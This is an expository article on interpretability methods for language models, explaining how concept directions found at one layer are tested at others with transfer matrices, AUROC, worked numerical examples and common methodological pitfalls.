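# Cross-layer transfer of concept directions in language models

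## Concept directions and the layers they come from

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. Texts with some property, such as a positive tone or a true claim, score higher along this vector than texts without that property. Language models compute their activations in a stack of layers, from about a dozen in small models to eighty or more in large ones, and researchers usually look for a direction at one layer at a time. They study cross-layer transfer by using a direction from one layer to score the activations of another. A transfer matrix is a table of the results, with a row for each layer that supplied a direction and a column for each layer that the direction scores.

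Researchers use concept directions to detect what a model's activations contain and to steer the model, which means adding the vector to the activations to change what the model writes. Both uses require choosing a layer.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Every layer then computes another list of numbers for each token and adds it to the list already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. For one token, after layer $\ell$, it is

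$$h_\ell = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_\ell$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $f_k$ is whatever layer $k$ added. Each $f_k$ has two parts: the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately.

Because of the addition, $h_0$, $h_1$ and every later $h_\ell$ must have the same number of dimensions, $d$, since two lists of numbers can only be added if they have the same length. In small models $d$ may be a few hundred, and in large ones it runs into the tens of thousands. A direction from layer 8 is also a list of $d$ numbers, so a researcher can apply it to the activations of layer 20 without conversion. This is impossible between two different models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) had to fit a linear map from one model's activations to another's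 before they could transfer a direction.

Equal length makes the operation possible but doesn't guarantee a sensible result. One reason to expect it might work is that information written into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, though Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove information. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) warn more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that two places in a network can have the same number of dimensions without sharing coordinates. Their clearest example is the query and key vectors in attention, whose coordinates one can rescale without changing what the model computes. The warning has less force within the residual stream, because each layer adds to the same running total, so any change of coordinates has to apply to the whole stream at once. Even so, a later layer may write the same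 concept along a different direction, so transfer between layers has to be tested by measurement.

### Two ways to find a direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) generated short positive and negative film reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it". They filled the gaps with two positive words (incredible, enjoyed) or two negative ones (horrible, hated), ran the reviews through a model, and recorded each layer's residual stream at the adjective. At any given layer, each review is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and the task is to find the direction that separates the positive points from the negative ones.

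The simplest method averages each group and subtracts. With $P$ for the set of positive reviews and $N$ for the set of negative ones, the difference-of-means direction at layer $\ell$ is

$$w_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x)$$

This vector points from the centre of the negative reviews to the centre of the positive ones. It involves no training.

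The other common method trains a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the activation as its input and leaves the language model itself unchanged. In its usual form, logistic regression, the probe estimates the probability that a review is positive as

$$p(\text{positive} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell(x) + b_\ell)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ until the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The weight vector $w_\ell$ then serves as the concept direction.

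The two methods treat the spread within each group differently. In a two-dimensional example, the positive and negative centres differ by (1, 1), so the difference of means weights both axes equally. The reviews within each group have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second, perhaps because the second axis also tracks review length. This makes the second axis a noisier guide to sentiment. The Fisher discriminant, a classical formula that divides out the within-group spread, gives the direction (1, 0.25), which relies mostly on the first axis. Sadeghi and Becker note that a logistic probe estimates the same direction when both groups are bell-shaped clouds with the same spread. In practice, $d$ usually exceeds the number of examples, so many different weight vectors separate the training set perfectly, and the probe's direction depends on how strongly training penalises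 large weights.

The two methods can find nearly the same direction on easy data. Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.991 (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular) between the mean-difference and logistic-regression directions in the first layer of GPT2-small, while a random direction had a similarity of 0.005 to either. That result comes from one layer and a very uniform set of sentences. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods more broadly, on 500 concepts and two layers in each of two Gemma models. Difference of means averaged 0.942 and the linear probe 0.940 on the detection score explained below, a difference that was not statistically significant. The choice of method therefore often matters little for detection at a single layer. But two vectors with equal detection scores at one layer aren't necessarily the same, and they may behave differently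 at another layer.

### From an activation to a score

A direction turns an activation into a single number by projection:

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

To score an activation, researchers multiply it by $w$ entry by entry and add the products. They often scale $w$ to length 1 first, so that the score measures how far the activation lies along the direction. With $w$ = (0.6, 0.8), a review with activation (3, 1) scores 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and one with activation (1, −1) scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

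Every token has its own activation, so a study also needs a rule for turning a text into one score. Sadeghi and Becker used only the last token and found that this separated their labels better than taking the highest score over all tokens. A study that compares layers has to use the same rule at each one, because otherwise differences in the scores could come from a change in token position as well as the change in layer.

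Projection onto a concept direction can detect the concept in text very different from the sentences used to find the direction. Tigges and colleagues projected tokens of ordinary web text onto their sentiment directions from GPT2-small, took the tokens with the most extreme scores, and asked GPT-4 to label them as positive or negative. The labels matched the sign of the score for 80% of tokens with the mean-difference direction and 89% with the logistic-regression direction. These percentages are rough because humans gave GPT-4's labels only a cursory check.

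Most work on this subject judges a set of scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three positive reviews score 2.6, 1.4 and 0.3, and three negative reviews score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.1. The positive review scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.9), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, negative examples tend to score higher than positive ones, and at 0 the direction still separates the two groups perfectly, but with every negative example above every positive one.

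AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also depends on a threshold. If scores above zero count as positive, the probe classifies five of the six reviews correctly. Adding 5 to all six scores makes every review count as positive, which lowers accuracy to one half but leaves the AUROC at 0.89. This matters for comparisons between layers, because each layer adds something to the residual stream and so can shift or stretch the scores of every example together. A threshold that suits layer 10 may be useless at layer 20 even if the direction still ranks the reviews correctly. A direction with a high AUROC at a new layer may therefore need a new threshold before it works as a detector there.

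### Relative depth

Models differ in their number of layers, so studies often give a layer's position as a share of the total. Layer 24 of a 28-layer model is at 24/28, or 86%. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how vision-language models read bar charts, instead counts layers from zero and divides by the number of layers minus one, which puts the last layer at 100% and layer 24 at 89%. It also cautions that two layers at the same relative depth may not perform the same computation.

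The depth at which a probe works best also varies with the property. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) covers truth probes in seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the best layer was always between 64% and 80% of depth. In the 7-billion-parameter model it was layer 19 of 28, or 68%. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a best layer at 85% of depth for a hallucination probe in a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The peak can also be nearly flat. In all three of Sadeghi and Becker's models, the AUROC at 44% of depth, averaged over their concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's. When the difference is that small, the choice of best layer may reflect little more than noise.

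### Readable properties and used properties

The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models represent many properties of their input as directions in activation space, which is why a projection can recover them. Yao and colleagues argue that this hypothesis is several related claims, because "direction" can mean the displacement between two groups of activations or the weights that read out a property, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

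A property is readable at a layer if a probe can recover it there, and it is used if the model's output depends on it. Sentiment appears to be both. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from the activations, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small transformers, with two layers and one attention head, on strings of nested brackets. Predicting a closing bracket in these strings requires finding the most recent bracket still open. Probes could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream, but deleting the depth directions had almost no effect on the predictions. Blocking the attention link between a closing bracket and its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a randomly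 chosen link. However, interventions inside the attention block suggested that depth does help to form that link. A deletion test therefore shows only that the model can do without a direction in one place, and the model may still use the information elsewhere.

Information can also persist to the final layer without reaching the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the model answered wrongly, a probe on its final-layer activations recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

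### What a per-layer curve leaves open

Researchers usually study a concept across depth by finding a direction at each layer, testing it on new examples at the same layer, and plotting the results. The curve shows which layers the concept can be read from. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) summarizes such curves with four numbers: mean accuracy, peak accuracy, the depth of the peak, and an accuracy-weighted average depth. None of these compares one layer's direction with another's, because each layer has a separately trained probe, which can use any information that works at that layer.

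Two layers can therefore have the same score and encode different things. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, so a per-layer curve would be nearly flat after that point. On negated versions of the statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored an AUROC of about 0, which means they ranked false statements above true ones. They would correctly rank "Paris is in France" above "Paris is in Spain", but would also rank the false "Paris is not in France" above the true "Paris is not in Spain". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence, so the early probes had not found truth in the same sense as the middle ones.

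Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared the directions themselves. He computed difference-of-means directions at every layer for 17 concepts in 29 models, then compared the directions at the start and end of the stretch of layers around a peak in separation. Their average cosine similarity was 0.285, far below the floor of 0.970 that he measured for estimation noise, so the directions change considerably with depth. But 0.285 is also well above the similarity of two random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, which is typically 0.02 or less. The similarity alone doesn't show whether the earlier direction would separate the later layer's examples. A transfer matrix tests this directly by scoring the examples at each layer with the directions from all the others.

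## How a transfer matrix is built

The transfer matrix comes from brain research, where *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) described a method called temporal generalization. It uses recordings of brain activity over time, such as electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. At each moment the sensors produce one list of numbers. A researcher trains a classifier on the lists from one moment, for example to tell whether a person has just heard a familiar sound or a new one, and then tests it on the lists from all the other moments. The scores fill a square table with a row for each training time and a column for each testing time.

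In one experiment, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that was either the same or different. Classifiers could distinguish the two cases from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the fifth sound, but each worked only near the time it was trained on. The high scores therefore lay in a narrow band along the diagonal, which suggests that the new sound sets off a series of different activity patterns. For a later response to rare melodies, the high scores filled a square, because one pattern persisted throughout.

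King and Dehaene simulated a source of activity that stays on, a chain of sources that are active one after another, and a source that comes back on later. All three had the same scores on the diagonal and differed only in the rest of the matrix, so the usual curve of decoding over time can't separate such cases.

In a language model, layers take the place of moments and the $d$ numbers of the residual stream take the place of the sensors. The analogy is fairly close, since the sensors stay in place during a recording and the residual stream keeps the same coordinates from layer to layer. However, a brain's response to the same stimulus varies a little each time, whereas a language model computes practically the same activations whenever it processes the same text. The spread within a class therefore comes from differences between the texts, so the results depend heavily on which texts the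 researcher picks.

### Definition and procedure

Let $w_i$ be the direction found at layer $i$ on a set of training texts, and let $P$ and $N$ be the positive and negative texts held out from training. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$T(i,j) = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{x \in P}\sum_{y \in N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,w_i \cdot h_j(x) > w_i \cdot h_j(y)\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 when the positive text scores higher, 0 when it scores lower, and one half when the two tie, so $T(i,j)$ is the AUROC of layer $i$'s direction on layer $j$'s activations. Each row contains the scores of one direction across all layers, and each column contains the scores of all the directions on one layer's activations. The diagonal is the ordinary per-layer curve.

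Building a transfer matrix starts with a contrast set, which is a set of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looks for a direction that marks a model's awareness of being tested. In one of its pairs, the user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated and offers the options (A) Yes and (B) No. The assistant answers A in the positive text and B in the negative one. If every positive text ended in A, the direction might only distinguish the two letters, so a contrast set of this form has to vary which letter means yes.

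Next the researcher splits the texts into a training set and a held-out set, and both members of a pair must go in the same set. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of texts, each built from a single question. The accompanying passage contradicted the known answer in one version but not in the other. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe was tested on near-copies of training examples, but with the opposite label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It was 0.56 when Yen kept the pairs together.

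A stricter split also holds out whole topics or templates. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". He sorted 18 types of prompt into eight groups, each with both safe and unsafe prompts, and always tested the probe on a group left out of its training. Predictions can be noticeably worse on new topics. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, predicted how strongly a model prefers different tasks. For Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlation between prediction and preference was 0.943 on ordinary held-out tasks and 0.872 on tasks whose topic was missing from training. In a transfer matrix, a direction that relies on topic words could score well at many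 layers because the words remain readable in all of them, and the researcher would mistake transfer of the topic for transfer of the concept.

The token position has to be the same in training and testing. Gilg and colleagues read the marker that ends the user's turn, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the prompt. Yen trained the probe at the last token of a prompt but applied it at the end of claims the model had written, and notes that the study did not analyse the effect of this shift. Such a shift would affect every cell of a matrix, including the diagonal. Small formatting errors can also affect the results. In an earlier version of Yen's code, Mistral-7B received two start-of-text markers instead of one, and the probe scored 0.534, close to chance. Removing the extra marker changed both the score and the layer that the selection rule picked.

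The researcher then runs every text through the model once, stores the activations at each layer, and computes one direction per layer from the training texts, always by the same method. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* did this for six datasets at all 80 layers of a model, which gave 480 difference-of-means directions, each scaled to length 1. It recorded each layer's output before the model added it to the residual stream. Those vectors have as many dimensions as the residual stream, but they contain only one layer's contribution, so a direction found in them may not separate anything in the residual stream itself. The rows and columns of the matrix have to use the same recorded quantity.

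Scoring takes little computation. In an 80-layer model, 80 directions applied at 80 layers give 6,400 cells, and the model doesn't have to run again. Every cell needs held-out texts, even off the diagonal. Much of what is in the residual stream at layer 10 is still there at layer 20 when the model reads the same text, so quirks of the texts used to train a layer 10 direction can inflate its score at both layers. King and Dehaene also require held-out data for every cell when the method is applied to brain recordings.

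### Repeats and intervals

Without intervals, readers of a transfer matrix may mistake noise for real differences between scores. The common remedy is the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets from the held-out texts, with replacement, and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the resulting scores. If several texts come from one template or concern one person, they should be drawn as a group. Yen drew claims grouped by the person they described and got an interval of 0.866 to 0.939 for one score. Drawing the claims individually gave almost the same interval, 0.863 to 0.940, because nearly every positive claim was about a different person. The two intervals could differ a lot if the test set had dozens of texts from each of a few templates.

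This kind of bootstrap keeps the direction fixed, so it misses the variation that comes from the choice of training texts. In Yen's tests, having the model generate the test claims again five times gave the AUROC a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.025, depending on the layer, while training the probe on 20 different splits gave 0.01 to 0.10. Repeating the split is therefore worthwhile, but the repeats overlap. Any two of Tsatsos's eight training sets shared six of their seven groups, and he warns that intervals treating the eight results as independent are too narrow.

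Cells in the same row share a direction and cells in the same column share activations, so a block of ten high cells is much weaker evidence than ten separate experiments. A separate comparison is also needed to show how well an arbitrary direction would have scored on the same texts, because the interval around a cell's score doesn't show this.

### A formula for one cell

One can calculate $T(i,j)$ exactly in a simple case. Suppose the activations of each class at layer $j$ follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$, which describes how much the activations vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. Let $\delta_j$ be the mean of the positive class minus the mean of the negative class.

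Projecting the two clouds onto $w_i$ gives two bell curves. Their centres are $w_i \cdot \delta_j$ apart and each has variance $w_i^\top \Sigma_j w_i$. Now draw one positive and one negative text at random and subtract the second score from the first. The result also follows a bell curve, with mean $w_i \cdot \delta_j$ and variance $2\,w_i^\top \Sigma_j w_i$, because the variances of independent quantities add up. The positive text scores higher whenever the result is above zero, and the probability of that is

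$$T(i,j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_i \cdot \delta_j}{\sqrt{2\, w_i^\top \Sigma_j\, w_i}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. It equals 0.5 at zero, 0.841 at 1 and 0.977 at 2.

In this formula, only $w_i$ comes from the extraction layer, and everything else comes from the reading layer. The length of $w_i$ cancels out, but reversing its sign turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. A score can be low because the class difference at layer $j$ is small or points away from $w_i$, which lowers the numerator. It can also be low because the texts vary a lot along $w_i$ for reasons unrelated to the concept, which raises the denominator. The formula requires only that the projected scores be roughly bell-shaped with similar spread in both classes, so it can be used even though real activations are never exactly Gaussian.

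### A three-layer example

This example uses a network with three layers and a two-dimensional residual stream, in which both classes have a variance of 1 in every direction. Each concept direction is the difference between the two class means, scaled to length 1.

| Layer | Class difference $\delta$ | Direction $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |

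To score layer 2's direction at layer 3, we take the dot product of (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 3), which is 2.12. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 1.5, so the score is $\Phi(1.5) = 0.933$. The other cells are computed the same way.

| | Read at layer 1 | Read at layer 2 | Read at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from layer 1 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.500 |
| Direction from layer 2 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.933 |
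| Direction from layer 3 | 0.500 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The diagonal rises from 0.921 to 0.977 to 0.983, so the concept gets steadily easier to read, but these three numbers don't show whether its direction changes. By layer 3 the concept lies along an axis perpendicular to its axis at layer 1, and a detector built at layer 1 does no better there than guessing. If the class differences had been (2, 0), (2.83, 0) and (3, 0), the signal would have grown along one axis. The diagonal would have been the same, but all three rows would have read 0.921, 0.977, 0.983.

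Real brain recordings show a similar pattern. *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* reports that classifiers' accuracy at identifying the object a person was seeing peaked at about 120 and 200 milliseconds. Classifiers from one peak did not work at the other, though there was some evidence that those from the first peak worked again after 350 milliseconds. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant* explains that if two decoders each work at their own time but fail at each other's, then different groups of neurons are active at the two times. This inference requires all four cells of the matrix, with each decoder tested at both times. A failure to transfer from layer 1 to layer 3 means little if layer 3's own direction also fails there, because the concept may be unreadable at that layer.

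Transfer is also not transitive. Layer 1's direction can work at layer 2, and layer 2's at layer 3, even though layer 1's fails at layer 3. Every pair of neighbouring layers in a network can therefore have a high transfer score even if the bottom layer's direction doesn't transfer to the top layer at all.

The matrix isn't symmetric. Layer 1's direction scores 0.921 at layer 2, but layer 2's direction scores only 0.841 at layer 1, even though the two directions are 45 degrees apart. The classes are 2.83 apart at layer 2 and 2 apart at layer 1, so a direction that is off by 45 degrees still separates them better at layer 2. King and Dehaene describe an asymmetry with a different cause. A classifier trained on clean data and tested on noisy data scores higher than one trained on noisy data and tested on clean data, because noise makes the trained classifier less accurate. This effect raises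 the scores of directions from the layers with the strongest signal, while the effect in the example raises the scores of directions tested at those layers. With few training texts, both effects occur and partly cancel.

Comparing the rows of a large matrix with its diagonal gives a useful summary. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, a study of how the brain follows speech sounds, does this by comparing how long each decoder keeps working with how long decoding works at all. In a language model, the same comparison can be made by counting layers instead of time. With a cut-off of 0.6, the example's diagonal is above the cut-off at all three layers, and its rows are above it at two, three and two layers, an average of 2.33. In the version with a single growing signal, the diagonal count and the row average would both be 3.

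### Accuracy, AUROC and the threshold

Two researchers can produce quite different matrices from the same activations and directions, partly because they use different measures. Layer 1's direction, tested at layer 1, separates the class centres by two standard deviations. This gives an AUROC of 0.921, an accuracy of 0.841 if the threshold lies halfway between the classes, and a correlation of 0.707 between the score and the label. Correlation suits properties that come in degrees, such as the preferences that Gilg and colleagues predicted, and its chance level is 0 rather than 0.5. AUROC flattens out near its maximum, so differences between layers that all separate the classes well may hardly be visible in an AUROC matrix. If the separation grows from three standard deviations to four, AUROC rises from 0.983 to 0.998, while correlation rises from 0.83 to 0.89.

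Accuracy also depends on whether the threshold moves with the direction. As with the six film reviews, a shift in all the scores can make an old threshold useless without changing the AUROC. King and Dehaene prefer AUROC because a classifier used away from its training time may put every trial in one category. Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) used King and Dehaene's method to study Greek word order in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*. When they applied a probe from late layers to early ones, it put nearly all sentences of both kinds in one class, for an accuracy of 49.3%.

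Carrying the threshold over makes sense if someone plans to run an existing detector at a new layer without new labels, because the detector would keep its old threshold. AUROC or a refitted threshold is better for testing whether the direction still separates the classes.

### Centring and scaling

Many researchers first centre the activations by subtracting the mean activation of the training texts, taken at either the extraction layer or the reading layer. The choice of layer doesn't affect AUROC, because subtracting either mean shifts all the scores in a cell by the same amount, but it does affect accuracy. If the classes are of equal size, subtracting the reading layer's mean has the same effect as moving the threshold to the midpoint between the classes' mean scores.

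Scaling the activations can cause more problems, because the probe's direction then depends on the standard deviation of each coordinate. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a logistic regression, so that coordinates with large values don't dominate. The probe's weights then apply to the scaled coordinates, and dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation gives the direction in the original activations.

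Suppose a probe has weights (1, 1) and both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 at the extraction layer. At the reading layer, the class difference is (2, 0) and the standard deviations within each class are 1 and 2. If the researcher keeps the extraction layer's scaling, the direction is still (1, 1) and the formula gives an AUROC of 0.736. If she rescales by the reading layer's values, the direction becomes (1, 0.5), which relies less on the noisy second coordinate, and the AUROC rises to 0.841. Rescaling is legitimate because it needs no labels, but it adapts the direction to the new layer, so the matrix no longer tests one fixed direction. Tsatsos, who moved probes from one model to another, kept the original model's scaling. A matrix meant to show whether the same direction works at other layers should also keep the extraction layer's scaling.

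Multiplying a whole layer's activations by one number does not affect AUROC, but dividing each text's activation by its own norm can, because the divisor differs from text to text and can change their order.

### The sign, and dividing by the diagonal

Some analyses fold AUROC scores around 0.5, treating 0.1 as equivalent to 0.9 because both lie 0.4 from chance. Yen tested significance this way, which is reasonable when the question is whether a probe's score differs from chance in either direction. A published matrix should still show whether each score is above or below 0.5. King and Dehaene cite a study in which a classifier trained on an image's position when the image appeared scored below chance when it disappeared, meaning the activity pattern had returned with its polarity reversed. Folding would have made this look like ordinary transfer. It would also have made the early-layer truth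 probes that ranked negated statements backwards, with an AUROC of about 0, look perfect. Folding also turns noise into apparent signal, because 0.45 and 0.55 both become 0.55, so a matrix of pure chance scores appears slightly above chance everywhere.

At some reading layers, the concept may be hard to read along any direction. To account for this, each cell can be divided by the diagonal entry in its column, $T(j,j)$, which shows how much of that layer's own separability the foreign direction retains. Plain division is misleading because chance is 0.5. In the three-layer example, the two cells at chance would become 0.54 (layer 3's direction at layer 1) and 0.51 (layer 1's direction at layer 3), though neither direction separates anything. Subtracting 0.5 from both numbers before dividing puts these two cells at 0 and the four cells with partial transfer between 0.81 and 0.90.

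Those four still differ because of the flattening near the top of the scale. Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to each AUROC before dividing removes the flattening, and all four cells become 0.707, the cosine of the 45-degree angle between the directions in each pair. The match is exact only when the spread is equal in every direction, but the calculation shows how much of a matrix's unevenness may come from the scale alone. Dividing gives misleading ratios where the diagonal is near chance. With 0.52 on the diagonal and 0.53 off it, the corrected ratio is 1.5, which would suggest that the other layer's direction is 50% better than the layer's own. The undivided matrix should always appear beside the divided one.

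### The last layer after normalisation

A model doesn't compute its output directly from the final residual stream. It first normalises it, and in many current models this step is RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\text{rms}(h)}$$

Here $\text{rms}(h)$ is the square root of the mean of the squared entries of $h$, and $g$ is a vector of learned factors that multiplies the result entry by entry.

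This becomes a problem because of how software returns activations. In the version of the Hugging Face library that Yen used, a request for the hidden states of a 28-layer model returns 29 entries. Entry 0 is the embedding and entries 1 to 27 are the residual stream after each layer, but entry 28 is the output of the final RMSNorm. Yen confirmed this in the library's source code and by measuring the activations, whose average length fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28. The probe had its highest AUROCs, 0.94 and 0.98, at layer 28, where the activations are on a different scale from those at the other layers.

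The change in average length alone wouldn't affect AUROC, but the factors $g$ do. Projecting a normalised activation onto $w$ amounts to using the direction $w \odot g$ on the original activation, which points in a different direction from $w$ unless all the factors are equal. Dividing by $\text{rms}(h)$ can also change the order of the texts. For example, with $w$ = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (2, 0) score 3 and 2 before normalisation. Their rms values are 3.54 and 1.41, so they score 0.85 and 1.41 afterwards, even with all factors at 1.

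Normalising the last layer's output before recording it affects the last row and column of a transfer matrix. A sudden drop there may come from the software's normalisation and not from anything the last layer did. Studies can avoid this problem by recording the output before the normalisation or by leaving the last layer out. Layer numbering can also differ between studies. Entry 20 of the software's list is the output of the twentieth layer, which a study that counts layers from zero would call layer 19.

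### Tables that compare two models

Some studies include tables that look like transfer matrices, but the rows are layers of one model and the columns are layers of another. Two separately trained models don't share a residual stream, so a direction from one generally does not represent the same concept in the other, even if their dimensions match. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Probes for trivia questions averaged an AUROC of 0.966 in their own model and 0.48 when applied directly to the same layer of the other model. Probes that used a representation built from 300 anchor examples averaged 0.94 across models.

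Transfer between unrelated models therefore needs a learned translation. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran the same texts through two models and fitted a linear regression that predicts coordinates in the first model from activations in the second. The texts needed no labels. The coordinates covered only the directions that a set of probes in the first model actually read. A probe trained on the first model could then score the translated activations of the second. Lee and Kondor repeated this for several pairs of layers, with Qwen2.5-7B as the source and Mistral-7B as one of the targets, and averaged the AUROC over five safety-related concepts:

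| Qwen2.5-7B layer | Mistral layer 8 | Mistral layer 16 | Mistral layer 24 | Mistral layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.629 | 0.593 | 0.626 | 0.606 |
| 14 | 0.857 | 0.855 | 0.876 | 0.851 |
| 21 | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.839 |
| 28 | 0.905 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.923 |

The scores depend heavily on the source layer and hardly at all on the target layer. The table shows how much of the information used by the Qwen probes a linear map can recover from each Mistral layer. It doesn't show that Mistral keeps these concepts along the same directions from layer 8 to layer 32, because Lee and Kondor fitted a new map for each cell, and such a map can make up for any rotation between one target layer and the next. Within a single model, a fitted map would hide the changes in direction between layers that a transfer matrix is meant to reveal. In the three-layer example, a map that turned the second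 axis onto the first could raise the score of layer 1's direction at layer 3 from 0.500 to 0.983.

How the translation is built also affects the result. Lee and Kondor tested transfer from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B on a privacy-violation concept that was not among the probes used to build the translation. Transfer scored 0.952 when they translated whole activations and 0.681 when they translated only the directions that the probes read.

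Models with a common ancestor are an exception. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged, at the same layer, to versions that had been trained further. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on the prompt set he used for training and cross-validation. Further training starts from the base model's weights, so the new model keeps the same coordinates and a probe can move between the two without a translation, much as it can between layers of one model.

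## Why a direction carries over to other layers, or fails to

A direction from layer 10 may work at layer 20 simply because the signal it picks up is still there. Because the residual stream is a running total, the activation at a later layer $j$ is the activation at layer $i$ plus whatever the layers in between have written:

$$h_j = h_i + f_{i+1} + f_{i+2} + \dots + f_j$$

The class differences follow the same rule. If $\Delta_k$ is the mean of $f_k$ over the positive texts minus its mean over the negative ones, then

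$$\delta_j = \delta_i + \Delta_{i+1} + \dots + \Delta_j$$

Projecting both sides onto $w_i$ gives the gap between the two classes along that direction at layer $j$:

$$w_i \cdot \delta_j = w_i \cdot \delta_i + \sum_{k=i+1}^{j} w_i \cdot \Delta_k$$

The first term on the right is the gap at the extraction layer, which is positive for any direction that works there. The sum is the later layers' contribution along the same direction. If they contribute nothing, the gap at layer $j$ equals the gap at layer $i$. A direction therefore transfers to later layers by default, and fails to do so only if the layers in between cancel the gap or add enough variance to obscure it.

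The equation holds no matter how complicated the computation inside a layer is, provided the model only adds each layer's output to the running total, as most current transformers do. Some older designs also normalise the running total after every addition, which rescales its earlier contents.

### Cancellation and added variance

In the three-layer example, the class difference went from (2, 0) to (2, 2) to (0, 3). Layer 2 added (0, 2), which is perpendicular to layer 1's direction, so the gap along that direction stayed at 2 and the AUROC stayed at 0.921. Layer 3 then added (−2, 1). The −2 removed the whole gap, so layer 1's direction separated the classes no better than chance.

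In a real network, the unrelated information that later layers write rarely cancels a signal this neatly. When the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the projection of an arbitrary vector onto a given direction is typically about 1/64 of the vector's length. Suppose the class difference at layer $i$ has length 2 and later layers add a difference of length 20 in an arbitrary direction. The gap along $w_i$ then changes by only about 0.3. If the added difference has length 200, the gap changes by about 3, which could more than double it or reverse its sign, pushing the AUROC below 0.5.

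A direction can also stop working while its gap stays the same. Later layers add information about the topic, the grammar and the likely next word, and some of it falls along $w_i$. If the gap remains 2 but the variance along $w_i$ within each class rises from 1 to 9, the AUROC drops from 0.921 to 0.681, even though no layer has removed anything. The variance can also shrink if what later layers add along $w_i$ tends to offset existing differences between texts.

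### Carried over or computed again

A high score at a later layer doesn't show that the later layer computes the concept. If no layer after layer 10 writes anything along that layer's sentiment direction, the direction scores as well at layer 20 as at layer 10, because the old signal is still in the residual stream. In another network, layer 15 might erase the signal, and layer 18 might recompute the sentiment and write it back along the same direction. The two networks can have identical scores at layer 20.

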